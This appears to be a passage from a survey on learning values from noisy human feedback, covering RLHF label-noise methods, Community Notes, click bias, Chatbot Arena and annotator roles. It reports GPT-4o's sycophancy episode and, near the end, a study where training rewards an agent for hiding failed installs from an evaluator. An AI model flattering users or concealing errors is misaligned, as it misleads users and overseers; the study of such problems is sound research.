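Liu, Lu and Sun then used the fitted value model to compare two chatbots, Zephyr and Dolly, on 805 prompts, counting a win only when the 95% interval for the score gap excluded zero. Zephyr's win rate was 50.4%, so it had just six more wins than losses. In one of the ties, Dolly wrote a film review that said Will Smith played the director James Cameron. The value model scored that review 0.472 and Zephyr's 0.494, with an interval of about ±1.16 around the difference, which is too wide for the model to be of much use in judging a single pair.

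In another application, a chatbot wrote 128 answers to each prompt, and the value model picked the best of the first N by either the highest score or the highest lower confidence limit. The second rule avoids answers whose scores are uncertain. A separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, rated the chosen answers to compare the two rules.

| Number of answers, N | Highest score | Highest lower limit |
|---|---|---|
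| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

Caution helped slightly at every N, and in 17 of the 20 comparisons once three variants of the selection rule are included. But both columns use the same jointly learned values, so the difference doesn't show whether modelling β improved them. Testing that would require a comparison with a value model fitted with β = 1 for everyone. The decline after N = 40 is more worrying. A value model that agreed with Eurus would do better with more answers to choose from, and even random picks would do no worse. With more answers available, this model seems to have selected ones that it overrated.

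### Errors that depend on the text

People may err more on some comparisons than on others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability for each comparison with a logistic regression:

ε = σ(ω·h + ω₀)

Here ε corresponds to 1 − η, and the features in h are the average and absolute difference of the two answers' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their current scores. FA-DPO first trains the weights ω using the partly trained chatbot, then alternates between updating ω and updating the chatbot.

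None of the features changes when the two answers are swapped. The response model can therefore represent that people often make mistakes when the answers are long, but not a systematic bias such as favouring the longer answer. Someone with that bias errs only when the shorter answer is better, whereas the formula gives the same flip probability whichever answer is better.

Xu and colleagues tested the method by deliberately reversing labels. They used a randomly initialized logistic model to compute a flip probability for every pair, and reversed the labels of pairs whose probability was above 0.8. They tuned the model to reach the desired total of reversals. To make the test harder, they gave the learner only the length features. The next table shows how often the trained model's scores ranked clean test pairs correctly when 40% of the training labels were reversed.

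| Chatbot and data | Best of five other methods | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 64.4% | 78.5% |

These gains are large, but the way the labels were reversed favors the method. Reversing every label above a threshold creates a region of the features where nearly all labels are wrong, which a logistic regression is good at finding. With no added reversals, FA-DPO ranked 73.1% of UltraFeedback test pairs correctly, compared with 70.8% for the best alternative. Its win rate over the starting chatbot was 66.9%, almost the same as plain DPO's 67.0%. The method's advantage therefore looks much smaller on real noise than on added noise.

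With 20% of the labels in HH_Golden reversed, training the response model first raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%. The theorems don't explain how both models become accurate when they are learned jointly, since one theorem assumes the flip probabilities are correct and the other assumes the values are.

### Anchored value models

Fang and colleagues tested their two-anchor method by training value models on each of four datasets with split votes: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, which has pairs with an agreed better answer, and on PPE-P, which uses people's preferences.

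| Training data and test | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian, no anchors | Gaussian, Skywork anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 82.1% |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 63.0% |
| PersonalLLM, PPE-P | 59.2% | 59.5% | 61.2% |

Learning the spread did little by itself, as expected if the feedback can't identify it. Adding anchors helped, but much more on RewardBench than on people's preferences. One anchored version trained on MultiPref scored 58.2% on PPE-P, below the 59.3% for plain Bradley–Terry.

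The anchors fix the scale and zero point, but they also add information from Skywork or DeepSeek about answer quality, which the other models were trained without. Training a Bradley–Terry model with the same extra labels would show how much of the gain comes from identification.

The learned spread helped in choosing answers. Ranking candidates by a low percentile of their score distribution, such as r − 0.67s for the 25th, gave better choices than ranking them by the mean, as scored by a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b. However, a value model that is adequate for choosing among existing answers can fail when a chatbot trains against it. The unanchored Gaussian model and a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes were about as good as ordinary Bradley–Terry at picking the best of several answers, but when a small chatbot trained against either one with PPO, its UltraRM-13b scores soon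 fell. With anchors, the scores stayed high throughout training.

### Losses without a response model

A program can also resist bad labels without estimating anyone's reliability. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, propose a loss for this purpose, Hölder-DPO. If the chatbot's scores give the recorded preference a probability p, the loss in their code is

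−(1 + γ)p^γ + γp^(γ+1)

where γ is a positive setting. Differentiating with respect to the score gap shows that each label pushes the gap with a strength proportional to p^γ(1 − p)². As p approaches zero, so does the push, and the program ignores labels that strongly contradict the model. The table compares this with plain DPO and with the label-flip model. Each entry gives the push relative to the push at p = 0.5.

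| Model's probability for the label, p | Plain DPO | Label-flip model, η = 0.9 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

The last two columns follow a similar pattern. Hölder-DPO has no parameter for the annotator, but it still treats a label as a probable error when the model gives that label a very low probability, so it runs the same risk of preserving the model's own mistakes. Unlike η, which can adapt to the data, γ is fixed. In *RE-PO*'s experiments, Hölder-DPO reached 30.1% on Mistral and 39.3% on Llama, compared with 28.5% and 40.8% for plain DPO and 35.5% and 44.1% for DPO with a learned η. These results come from a paper on a competing method, and a different γ might have done better.

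*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that drops suspicious labels. It pairs labelled texts with the value model's predictions for texts, and gives each pair a penalty that grows with the difference in meaning between the two texts and with the mismatch between label and prediction. The method looks for the pairing with the lowest total penalty that uses only a share κ of the data, and the leftover labels don't affect training. If nine of ten similar answers are labelled "helpful" and the tenth "unhelpful", matching the tenth adds a large penalty, so it will probably be dropped.

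Pan and colleagues reversed training labels in three datasets and measured the squared error on clean test labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Best method that estimates label-error rates | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.065 |
| Best other selection or reweighting method | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| Optimal transport | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

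Estimating error rates clearly beat ordinary training here but didn't beat selecting data. However, none of these methods used information about who gave each label, which is what would help an explicit response model most. The lead over the best rival is also small. Training a Qwen chatbot with the cleaned value models raised its score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 0.727 to 0.745.

The method still needs an assumption about errors. It worked best when κ was about one minus the share of reversed labels, but developers don't know that share in real data. Pan and colleagues also note that the method assumes correct labels are more consistent across similar texts than wrong ones. If annotators consistently overrate confident but false answers, the method will keep their labels because they agree with one another, and discard the label of the one annotator who checked the facts.

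Estimates of the true error rate vary too much to determine κ. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that disagree with a classifier's predictions, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP. If nearly half of SHP's labels were random errors, the dataset would contain almost no information about preferences. It seems more likely that the classifier couldn't predict them because the comparisons were close or people's tastes differed.

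### Accuracy and win rate can come apart

Xu and colleagues report both how well the trained model's scores rank clean test pairs and how often its answers beat those of the starting chatbot. For Pythia-1B, the two measures often didn't rise and fall together.

| Data and method | Labels reversed | Ranking accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, plain DPO | 0% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| UltraFeedback, plain DPO | 40% | 51.9% | 64.4% |
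| UltraFeedback, smoothed DPO | 0% | 67.2% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback, smoothed DPO | 40% | 53.9% | 67.1% |
| HH_Golden, plain DPO | 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| HH_Golden, plain DPO | 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% |

On UltraFeedback, reversing 40% of the labels left the scores barely better than chance at telling good answers from bad, yet the chatbot won about as many comparisons as before. On HH_Golden, ranking accuracy stayed high after 10% of the labels were reversed, but the chatbot went from winning most comparisons to losing two-thirds of them.

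The likely reason is that the rejected answers in the two datasets differ in quality. If both answers in a typical UltraFeedback pair are better than what a small chatbot would write, then training on either one improves the chatbot, even when the label is backwards. In HH_Golden the rejected answers are much worse than the preferred ones, so a few reversed labels can teach the chatbot to write bad answers even though most pairs are still ranked correctly.

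A rise of a few points in win rate can therefore come from imitating better text, even if the program has learned nothing more about what the annotators value. This matters most for the MultiPref results, where the chatbots learned from human labels but only AI judges scored their answers. A more direct test would hold back some of each annotator's comparisons from training and have the annotator repeat some of them later. A good response model should predict which annotators will contradict themselves and which will disagree with the majority.

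## Rating and ranking systems in public use

Some public platforms also estimate values and answering habits together from the ratings, clicks or votes of very large numbers of people. Observers can check whether the resulting scores are stable or drift, and whether organized groups can manipulate them. They can't compare the scores with true values, because there is no record of how helpful each note or how relevant each web page really is.

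### Community Notes: ratings and viewpoints

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch* (the programme's original name), describe how the scoring works. Counting a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, the algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

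predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's score. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a viewpoint axis, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The term i_n serves as the value model, and the other terms form the response model. The algorithm infers the axis from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's politics.

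Reversing the signs of both f_u and f_n leaves their product unchanged, so the sign ambiguity is harmless here. The sign of the note's score is fixed because the score enters every prediction with a coefficient of 1. This amounts to assuming that, viewpoint aside, everyone rates better notes higher.

Gradient descent fits all these parameters together by minimizing the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large values (regularization). The penalty is 0.15 times the squares of μ, i_u and i_n, but only 0.03 times the squares of f_u and f_n. These two weights largely determine what counts as viewpoint in the model.

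Suppose every rater of a note has f_u = 1 and rates it 0.5 above their usual level, μ + i_u. The ratings then determine only the sum i_n + f_n, and the split depends on the penalties. Because the penalty on i_n is five times as heavy, f_n ends up five times as large as i_n. This leaves i_n well below 0.40, the minimum score at which X published notes in 2022.

| Who approves of the note | Penalty on i_n | Penalty on f_n | Score, i_n | Published? |
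|---|---|---|---|---|
| One side only | 0.15 | 0.03 | about 0.08 | No |
| One side only | 0.03 | 0.15 | about 0.41 | Yes |
| Both sides equally | 0.15 | 0.03 | at least 0.43 | Yes |

The first two rows describe identical ratings. Wojcik and colleagues chose the penalties in the first row because they thought showing a bad note would do more damage than missing a good one.

After a first fit, the algorithm gives each note a provisional label and drops raters who matched fewer than 66% of these labels, along with people whose own notes did badly. It then fits the model again on the remaining ratings. In the 2022 data, the filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. To prevent raters from passing the filter by copying a note's label, the algorithm checks only ratings made before the note had one. But it measures reliability by agreement with the first fit, so it can exclude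 people who would have corrected a mistake in that fit.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the selected notes on Twitter users outside the programme. In an April 2022 survey, people who saw a post with a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's claim than people who saw the post alone. In an earlier survey, the reduction was 41% for notes chosen by this kind of algorithm and 22% for notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful. They also used the earlier survey to choose among algorithms, so the 41% is probably an overestimate. On the live site, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the posts. The notes affected what people believed and shared, but a persuasive note that was wrong could do the same.

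### Audits of Community Notes

X publishes the algorithm and the ratings so that anyone can check them. When *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm, 99.7% of the resulting statuses matched the real ones. Researchers can therefore change one thing, rerun the algorithm and see the effect.

*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) removed the most active raters and found that note statuses of every kind changed. The live system is probably somewhat steadier, because X stops rescoring notes after 14 days and the experiment switched that rule off. Removing the most active raters also removes a lot of data, and the experiment doesn't show whether the old or the new statuses were better.

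Even without such interventions, a published note can disappear again as new ratings come in, as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains. Columbia Journalism Review describes one note that gained helpful status about three hours after it was proposed. The author of the disputed post then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later it lost that status. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but it makes manipulation a more likely explanation than raters honestly changing their minds.

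The published formula gives every remaining rater the same influence over a note's score. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) replaces i_n with ρ_u · i_n, where ρ_u is in effect a rationality coefficient for each rater. The coefficient must be zero or more, which rules out a sign flip, and a penalty pulls it towards 1, which helps to fix the scale. Training alternates for five rounds between gradient descent on the other parameters and an exact solution for the coefficients.

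Goyal and colleagues fitted this model to 45 million ratings that about 412,000 people made in the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Most coefficients were near 1, with 0.48 at the 1st percentile and 1.45 at the 99th. To test whether the differences between people were real, they split each person's ratings at random and made a simpler estimate of the coefficient from each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.33 for people with 20 to 50 ratings and at 0.89 for people with at least 500.

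Raters differ in a stable way, but a stable habit of going along with others would give the same result. Goyal and colleagues reply that the viewpoint term already accounts for ideological conformity, but it wouldn't account for an error that people on both sides share, such as trusting any note with an official-looking link. The same data also show that one plausible measure of reliability, how well the original model predicts a rater's ratings, would fail badly. It would give the most influence to strong partisans, since someone who always sides with their own camp is very predictable.

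The new model needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach a given accuracy, measured as closeness to the same model's estimate from later data. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a model that quickly settled on a biased answer would also do well on this measure. When they added coordinated attacks to the real data, the average squared change in the targeted notes' scores was 8–39% smaller than under the original formula.

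Only the simulated data included true scores to compare with the models' estimates. When half of the raters ignored quality, the squared error was 0.204 for the new model and 0.324 for the old one, on a scale where the true scores have a variance of 1. With no such raters, it was 0.101 for the new model and 0.107 for the old one. The simulated bad raters followed their ideology, answered at random or always gave the same rating. None of them made mistakes that raters across the ideological spectrum might share.

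After criticism that Community Notes appeared too slowly, X announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

### Clicks and position on the page

People often click on the first search result partly because it comes first. Many companies deal with this by training two neural networks, called towers, on the same clicks. One estimates how relevant a page is to the search, and the other estimates the effect of its position:

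P(click) = σ(γ + θ_k)

Here γ is the page's relevance and θ_k is the effect of being in position k. After training, the search engine ranks results by the relevance tower alone. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) cites such models at Airbnb and Yandex. It also cites an earlier one at YouTube, where Zhao and colleagues (2019) recommended videos using several kinds of feedback besides clicks.

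Suppose a search engine always lists page A first and page B second, and users click A in 50% of searches and B in 27%. More data from the same layout can't show how much of the difference comes from position. The same problem arises when an answer always appears on the left of the screen.

Showing A in second place now and then would reveal how much of the difference comes from position. If A also gets clicks in 27% of searches there, position explains the whole difference and the pages are equally relevant. Hager and colleagues explain that not every page has to appear in every position, as long as swaps link all the positions in a chain, so that some page appears in both first and second place, another in both second and third, and so on. One arbitrary constant then remains, and setting θ_1 to zero removes it.

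They also prove that similar pages can approximately replace swaps. A page ranked first in one search may closely resemble a page ranked third in another, where the competition is stronger. If the relevance tower must give similar pages similar scores, the difference in their clicks reveals the effect of position. The argument weakens as designers add features, because two pages are less likely to match on all of them, or if the network is flexible enough to give near-identical pages very different scores. Position is also often only one of several influences. With five positions, three types of content and two types of device, there are 30 combinations to link.

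### When the past ranking was already good

Earlier simulations found that two-tower models got worse as the ranking that produced their training data got better. Hager and colleagues show that, given unlimited data, the past ranking has no effect on the estimates if the model can represent people's clicking exactly and the data identify its parameters. The intuitive explanation for the simulation results is therefore incomplete. Relevant pages are usually at the top, which makes the effects of relevance and position on clicks hard to separate, but this isn't enough to cause an error.

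The new model can misestimate the effect of position when the old ranking used information that the model lacks. Suppose two pages have identical inputs to the model, but one has a relevance of 1 and the other −1. The old system ranked the more relevant page first, perhaps because it had data showing that the other was out of date. Being in second place lowers the log-odds of a click by 0.7. The model has to give both pages the same relevance, so it attributes the whole difference in clicks to position.

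| Past ranking | Clicks in first place | Clicks in second place | Estimated effect of second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better page always first | 73% | 16% | −2.7 |
| Random order | 50% | 37% | −0.55 |
| Worse page always first | 27% | 58% | +1.3 |

With the good ranking, the model overestimates the effect of second place almost fourfold. It will then overrate other pages that got a few clicks low in the results. Even with the random order, the model doesn't recover the true figure exactly, because it still can't distinguish between the two pages.

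Hager and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a million search sessions using data from the search engine Bing. The old ranking used 136 features of each page, and the new model used only 100. The estimated position effects were less accurate when the old ranking was less random, and a ranking that put the worst pages first made them just as inaccurate as one that put the best first. They also found that earlier simulations had exaggerated the problem by sorting pages by experts' relevance labels, which the available features can't fully predict.

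One partial remedy is to weight each observation by the inverse of the chance that the page would appear in that position. If the better page came first in 90% of sessions, each session with the reverse order would count nine times as much. In the simulations, this brought the estimates close to those from random rankings. Weighting can't help if the order never varies, and it doesn't correct the error from the missing features. Since the clicks were simulated, the experiments show how the problem arises but not how large it is on any real search engine.

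### Chatbot votes and writing style

Chatbot Arena, now run by LMArena, ranks chatbots by people's votes between pairs of answers. It originally used the plain Bradley–Terry model, so a chatbot that won votes by writing at length looked stronger. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + c · z)

The s values are the chatbots' strengths, z lists the differences in style between the two answers, and c measures how much each difference sways voters. LMSYS included length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, then normalized the result. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore matters far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. An ordinary logistic regression fits the strengths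 and style effects together.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, while the others were between 0.019 and 0.031. If two chatbots are equally strong, one unit of normalized length difference raises the chance that the one with the longer response wins from 50% to 56%. Controlling for style changed some ranks a good deal.

| Chatbot | Rank overall, before → after | Rank on hard prompts, before → after |
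|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

The separation works only because each chatbot's style varies from one answer to the next. If one chatbot always wrote twice as much as every other, it would be hard to tell from the votes whether people liked its length or its content. Similarly, if a page always appears in the same position, clicks can't be used to separate the effect of the page from the effect of its position.

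A more serious objection to style control is that length can be part of what makes an answer good. LMSYS points out that working through a reasoning problem step by step may make an answer both longer and better. Style control could then attribute votes to length when voters were rewarding the reasoning, and lower a chatbot's rating for explaining its answers. The votes alone don't show how often this happens.

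The result also depends on which features the designers control for. When LMSYS controlled only for formatting, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Adding length reduced it to 0.031, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be long. Adding another feature could change the estimates again, including the chatbots' scores. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer. LMSYS concedes that the choice of controls is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

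Experiments could answer part of the objection, and LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials. Researchers could have people vote on versions of an answer that differ in length but make the same points. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji did something related. They gave human and AI judges answers with deliberate flaws and found that the judges were too lenient towards factual errors. Because they had inserted the errors themselves, they could check the judgments against known flaws, a check that ordinary votes lack.

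### Thumbs-up as a reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI says in the post that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, but doesn't mention any attempt to correct for this.

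A response model would have needed at least a term for agreement, much like the terms for position and length:

P(thumbs-up) = σ(r + b · a)

Here r is how good the answer is for the person, a is how much it agrees with them, and b is how much agreement sways their rating. Suppose b is 2. An honest answer with r = 1 and a = 0 gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time, while a flattering one with r = 0 and a = 1 gets it 88% of the time. A value model without the agreement term would score the flattering answer at 2 and the honest one at 1. The bias also matters more for chatbots than for search, where a page can't change its own ranking, because training can keep making a chatbot more agreeable as long as that earns more reward.

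The model would also have to account for people who press neither button, since those who do press one may be unusually pleased or annoyed. The timing of feedback is even harder to handle, because someone may click thumbs-up when the chatbot encourages a rash decision and regret the decision a month later. In its first post about the episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

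More thumbs ratings wouldn't have been enough to estimate b. Agreeable answers may get more approval because people overrate them or because they are better, and the ratings would be the same in both cases. OpenAI's tests of the update on a small number of users had the same problem. They relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they could share the bias of the new reward. The results were good, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the chatbot's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' feedback and later called that the wrong decision. To estimate b, it would have needed judgments that didn't depend on the user's immediate reaction, such as experts' ratings of the same answers or the users' own ratings some weeks later.

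## Arguments about what counts as an error

A thumbs-up for a flattering answer is accurate if the designers wanted to learn what pleases people, but it may be biased if they wanted to learn what is good for people. A better-fitting model can't determine whether the rating is an error, so the designers have to decide which part of the feedback to keep. Their decision is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

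### Three roles for annotators

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. Under extension, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, so the designers can overrule any answer they disagree with. Under evidence, they help the designers learn facts or what a community thinks. Under authority, they decide how the system should behave, much as a small legislature would, and the designers have a reason to comply even when they disagree.

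Coyne doesn't think being hired to label text is enough to give people authority. They would also have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the designers would have to consent to their decisions. One objection is that annotators answer to the designers, who set up the process. Coyne replies that governments create agencies and then let them operate independently. The analogy is weaker if the designers also choose which answers the annotators compare, since that limits what the annotators can decide.

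Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about the outlook for an advanced cancer. Answer A bluntly gives a five-year survival rate of 10%. Answer B says that outcomes vary and suggests talking to a doctor. Six annotators prefer A and four prefer B.

| Role | What counts as an error | What the model learns from the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Departing from the designers' view | The designers would almost certainly prefer B |
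| Evidence about a fact | Being wrong about the fact | A is more accurate, with 84% probability |
| Evidence about a community | Misreporting what people prefer | About 60% of people prefer A |
| Authority | Recording one's own decision wrongly | A wins under majority rule |

Under extension, the annotator reliability η is the probability that an annotator gives the designers' answer, and the designers can estimate it from test questions they have answered themselves. Suppose the six annotators who chose A match the designers on 55% of these questions, and the four who chose B match them on 90%. If errors are independent, each vote shifts the log-odds by ln(η/(1 − η)), which is 0.2 for each A vote and 2.2 for each B vote. The B votes total 8.8 and the A votes 1.2, so B wins despite having fewer votes.

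If people are asked which of two answers is more accurate, η is the probability that a person chooses correctly. With η = 0.7 for everybody, a vote of six to four for A makes it 84% likely that A is more accurate, and a vote of sixty to forty would make it nearly certain. But people who are right 70% of the time should split about seventy to thirty, so a sixty–forty vote would also suggest that they share some errors or are less reliable than assumed.

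If the designers want to know what the public prefers, the four votes out of ten for B aren't errors. The Bradley–Terry model converts A's 60% share into a score gap of 0.4. With ten votes, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, so most people might prefer B.

If annotators have authority over the right answer, the response model should correct only slips such as misclicks, and the result depends on the voting rule. Suppose three of the ten annotators are cancer patients, and all three chose B, as did one of the other seven. A rule that gives patients half of the total weight would select B by 57% to 43%. Coyne argues that designers have to choose the rule on moral grounds, because no statistical test can show which one is fair.

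Many joint learning methods estimate reliability from agreement with other annotators or with a partly trained model. Coyne considers agreement a sensible check under extension or for facts, but not under authority or for a community's preferences, where there is no reason to expect people to agree. Designers who use these methods have therefore chosen a role for their annotators, perhaps without noticing. That choice also determines whether the PRISM coefficients measure reliability or closeness to the majority.

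Developers have made different choices. Coyne cites the researchers behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot, who wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Researchers at Anthropic let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement.

Instructions to annotators often leave the annotators' role unclear. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which could mean by the company's standards, their own or the public's. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why annotators often disagree. If two careful people answer different questions, a response model that assumes they answered the same one will treat at least one of them as unreliable.

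Coyne recommends asking about each quality separately. In the cancer example, the survival rate is a fact, and Coyne would mostly leave tone to the designers because the chatbot is their product. Perhaps the public should decide whether a chatbot should volunteer such bad news. Joint learning would then need a value model and a response model for each quality. Coyne leaves open how much weight each quality should get. The scale ambiguity makes the weights harder to set, because accuracy points and tone points have no common unit unless the designers supply an anchor.

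### Noise or plural values

The case for treating disagreement as noise is strongest when a question has a right answer. If 40% of annotators approve of a wrong dose of medicine, a value model that preserves the split will treat that dose as partly right. People also contradict themselves by mistake, as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did after three days, and such slips shouldn't be preserved as minority views.

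The case for plural values is that removing outliers and averaging the rest can erase a minority's preferences even when everyone answered carefully. Coyne calls this majoritarian collapse and says it happens when methods suited to extension are applied to questions about what a population wants or should decide.

Dissent can be valuable even when the question is factual. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular position may notice things that outsiders miss. The three cancer patients might know from experience that being told a bare survival rate does harm that the other seven annotators don't foresee. A program that lowered its estimate of the patients' reliability because they were outvoted would then give too little weight to some of its best evidence.

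Asking the annotators the same question again would help show which explanation is right. If all ten had the same slight preference for A and chose it 60% of the time, each would repeat their earlier choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If six firmly preferred A and four firmly preferred B, they would nearly always repeat their choices. But a consistent choice can still be a mistake, because someone who is always misled by confident wording is as consistent as someone who values frankness.

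### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A careful evaluator with settled values can still give misleading feedback if they can't see everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who forms a belief about what happened from what is visible, then compares expected values by the Bradley–Terry rule. Standard training treats these comparisons as judgments of what actually happened, so even with unlimited data it learns how good the system's behaviour looks to the evaluator.

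In one example, an AI agent has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point, and can now try to install a second program, CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and in the version below a hidden failure subtracts 6. The evaluator sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped after installing the driver, or it may have failed to install CUDA and hidden the failure.

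| Chance of success | Evaluator's suspicion of a silent log | What the agent does next | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 50% | 50% | Installs and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 50% | Installs and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 90% | Stops | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | 90% | Installs and logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | 90% | Installs and hides errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

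When success and suspicion are both at 50%, the evaluator values a silent log at 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2 and a logged failure at −4, so training favours hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent's policy looks better than the best policy does and leads the evaluator to overestimate its results more.

When success is unlikely and the evaluator is very suspicious, the agent should stop. But the evaluator will judge a silent log harshly, so training favours a visible attempt that will probably fail. In this behaviour, called overjustification, the agent gives up true value to stop the evaluator from underestimating it. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they worked hard, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

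Suppose each course of events always produces the same observations, and compare a policy that looks best without being best with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. On average, the evaluator must overestimate the first policy more, underestimate it less, or both. This follows from the definition of apparent value as true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, because the first policy has a lower true value but a higher apparent value.

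Neither β nor η can represent this problem, because the evaluator makes no mistake in turning beliefs into answers. Others who read the same log and share those beliefs would agree, so a method that relies on agreement would rate them all as reliable. The response model needs to describe what people believe. This also matters if beliefs about a system's competence affect feedback, as Dandekar and colleagues found.

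### What a model of beliefs can recover

If the designers know what the evaluator believes after seeing each log, they can apply the feedback to the events the evaluator had in mind. The feedback then determines the value of each course of events, except for an added constant and any changes that cancel out under the evaluator's beliefs.

In the CUDA example, the values can change without changing the predicted feedback, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose both kinds of success are worth 10 points and the evaluator considers them equally likely. Values of 30 with suppression and −10 without it have the same average, so they predict the same feedback, but an agent trained on them would always suppress errors. In another example, the agent can prove that an installation succeeded by producing a long log that the evaluator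 would rather not read. In that case, the feedback determines the values up to a constant.

Lang and colleagues tried both methods in four simulated settings. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while training with the correct beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, since the theory predicts that the feedback there still fits several sets of values. They also prove that when no ambiguity of this kind remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. When ambiguity does remain, modelling beliefs can produce values that fit the feedback but lead to worse behaviour than ordinary training does, as one of their examples shows.

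Nobody could write down an evaluator's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether code is valid or contains a security flaw. For each feature, the strength of the evaluator's belief that it is present is multiplied by how much they value it, and the evaluator's score for a program is the sum of these products.

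To adapt one of their examples, suppose valid code earns 1 point and a security flaw subtracts 5 points. A reviewer misses the flaw in one valid program and scores it 1. If the reviewer never notices a flaw in any program, the scores contain no information about how much flaws matter, and a value model that rewards flaws fits the scores as well as one that penalizes them. But if the reviewer notices a flaw in another valid program and scores it −4, the designers can infer from the difference that a flaw subtracts 5 points, and that the first program is also worth −4 despite its score of 1.

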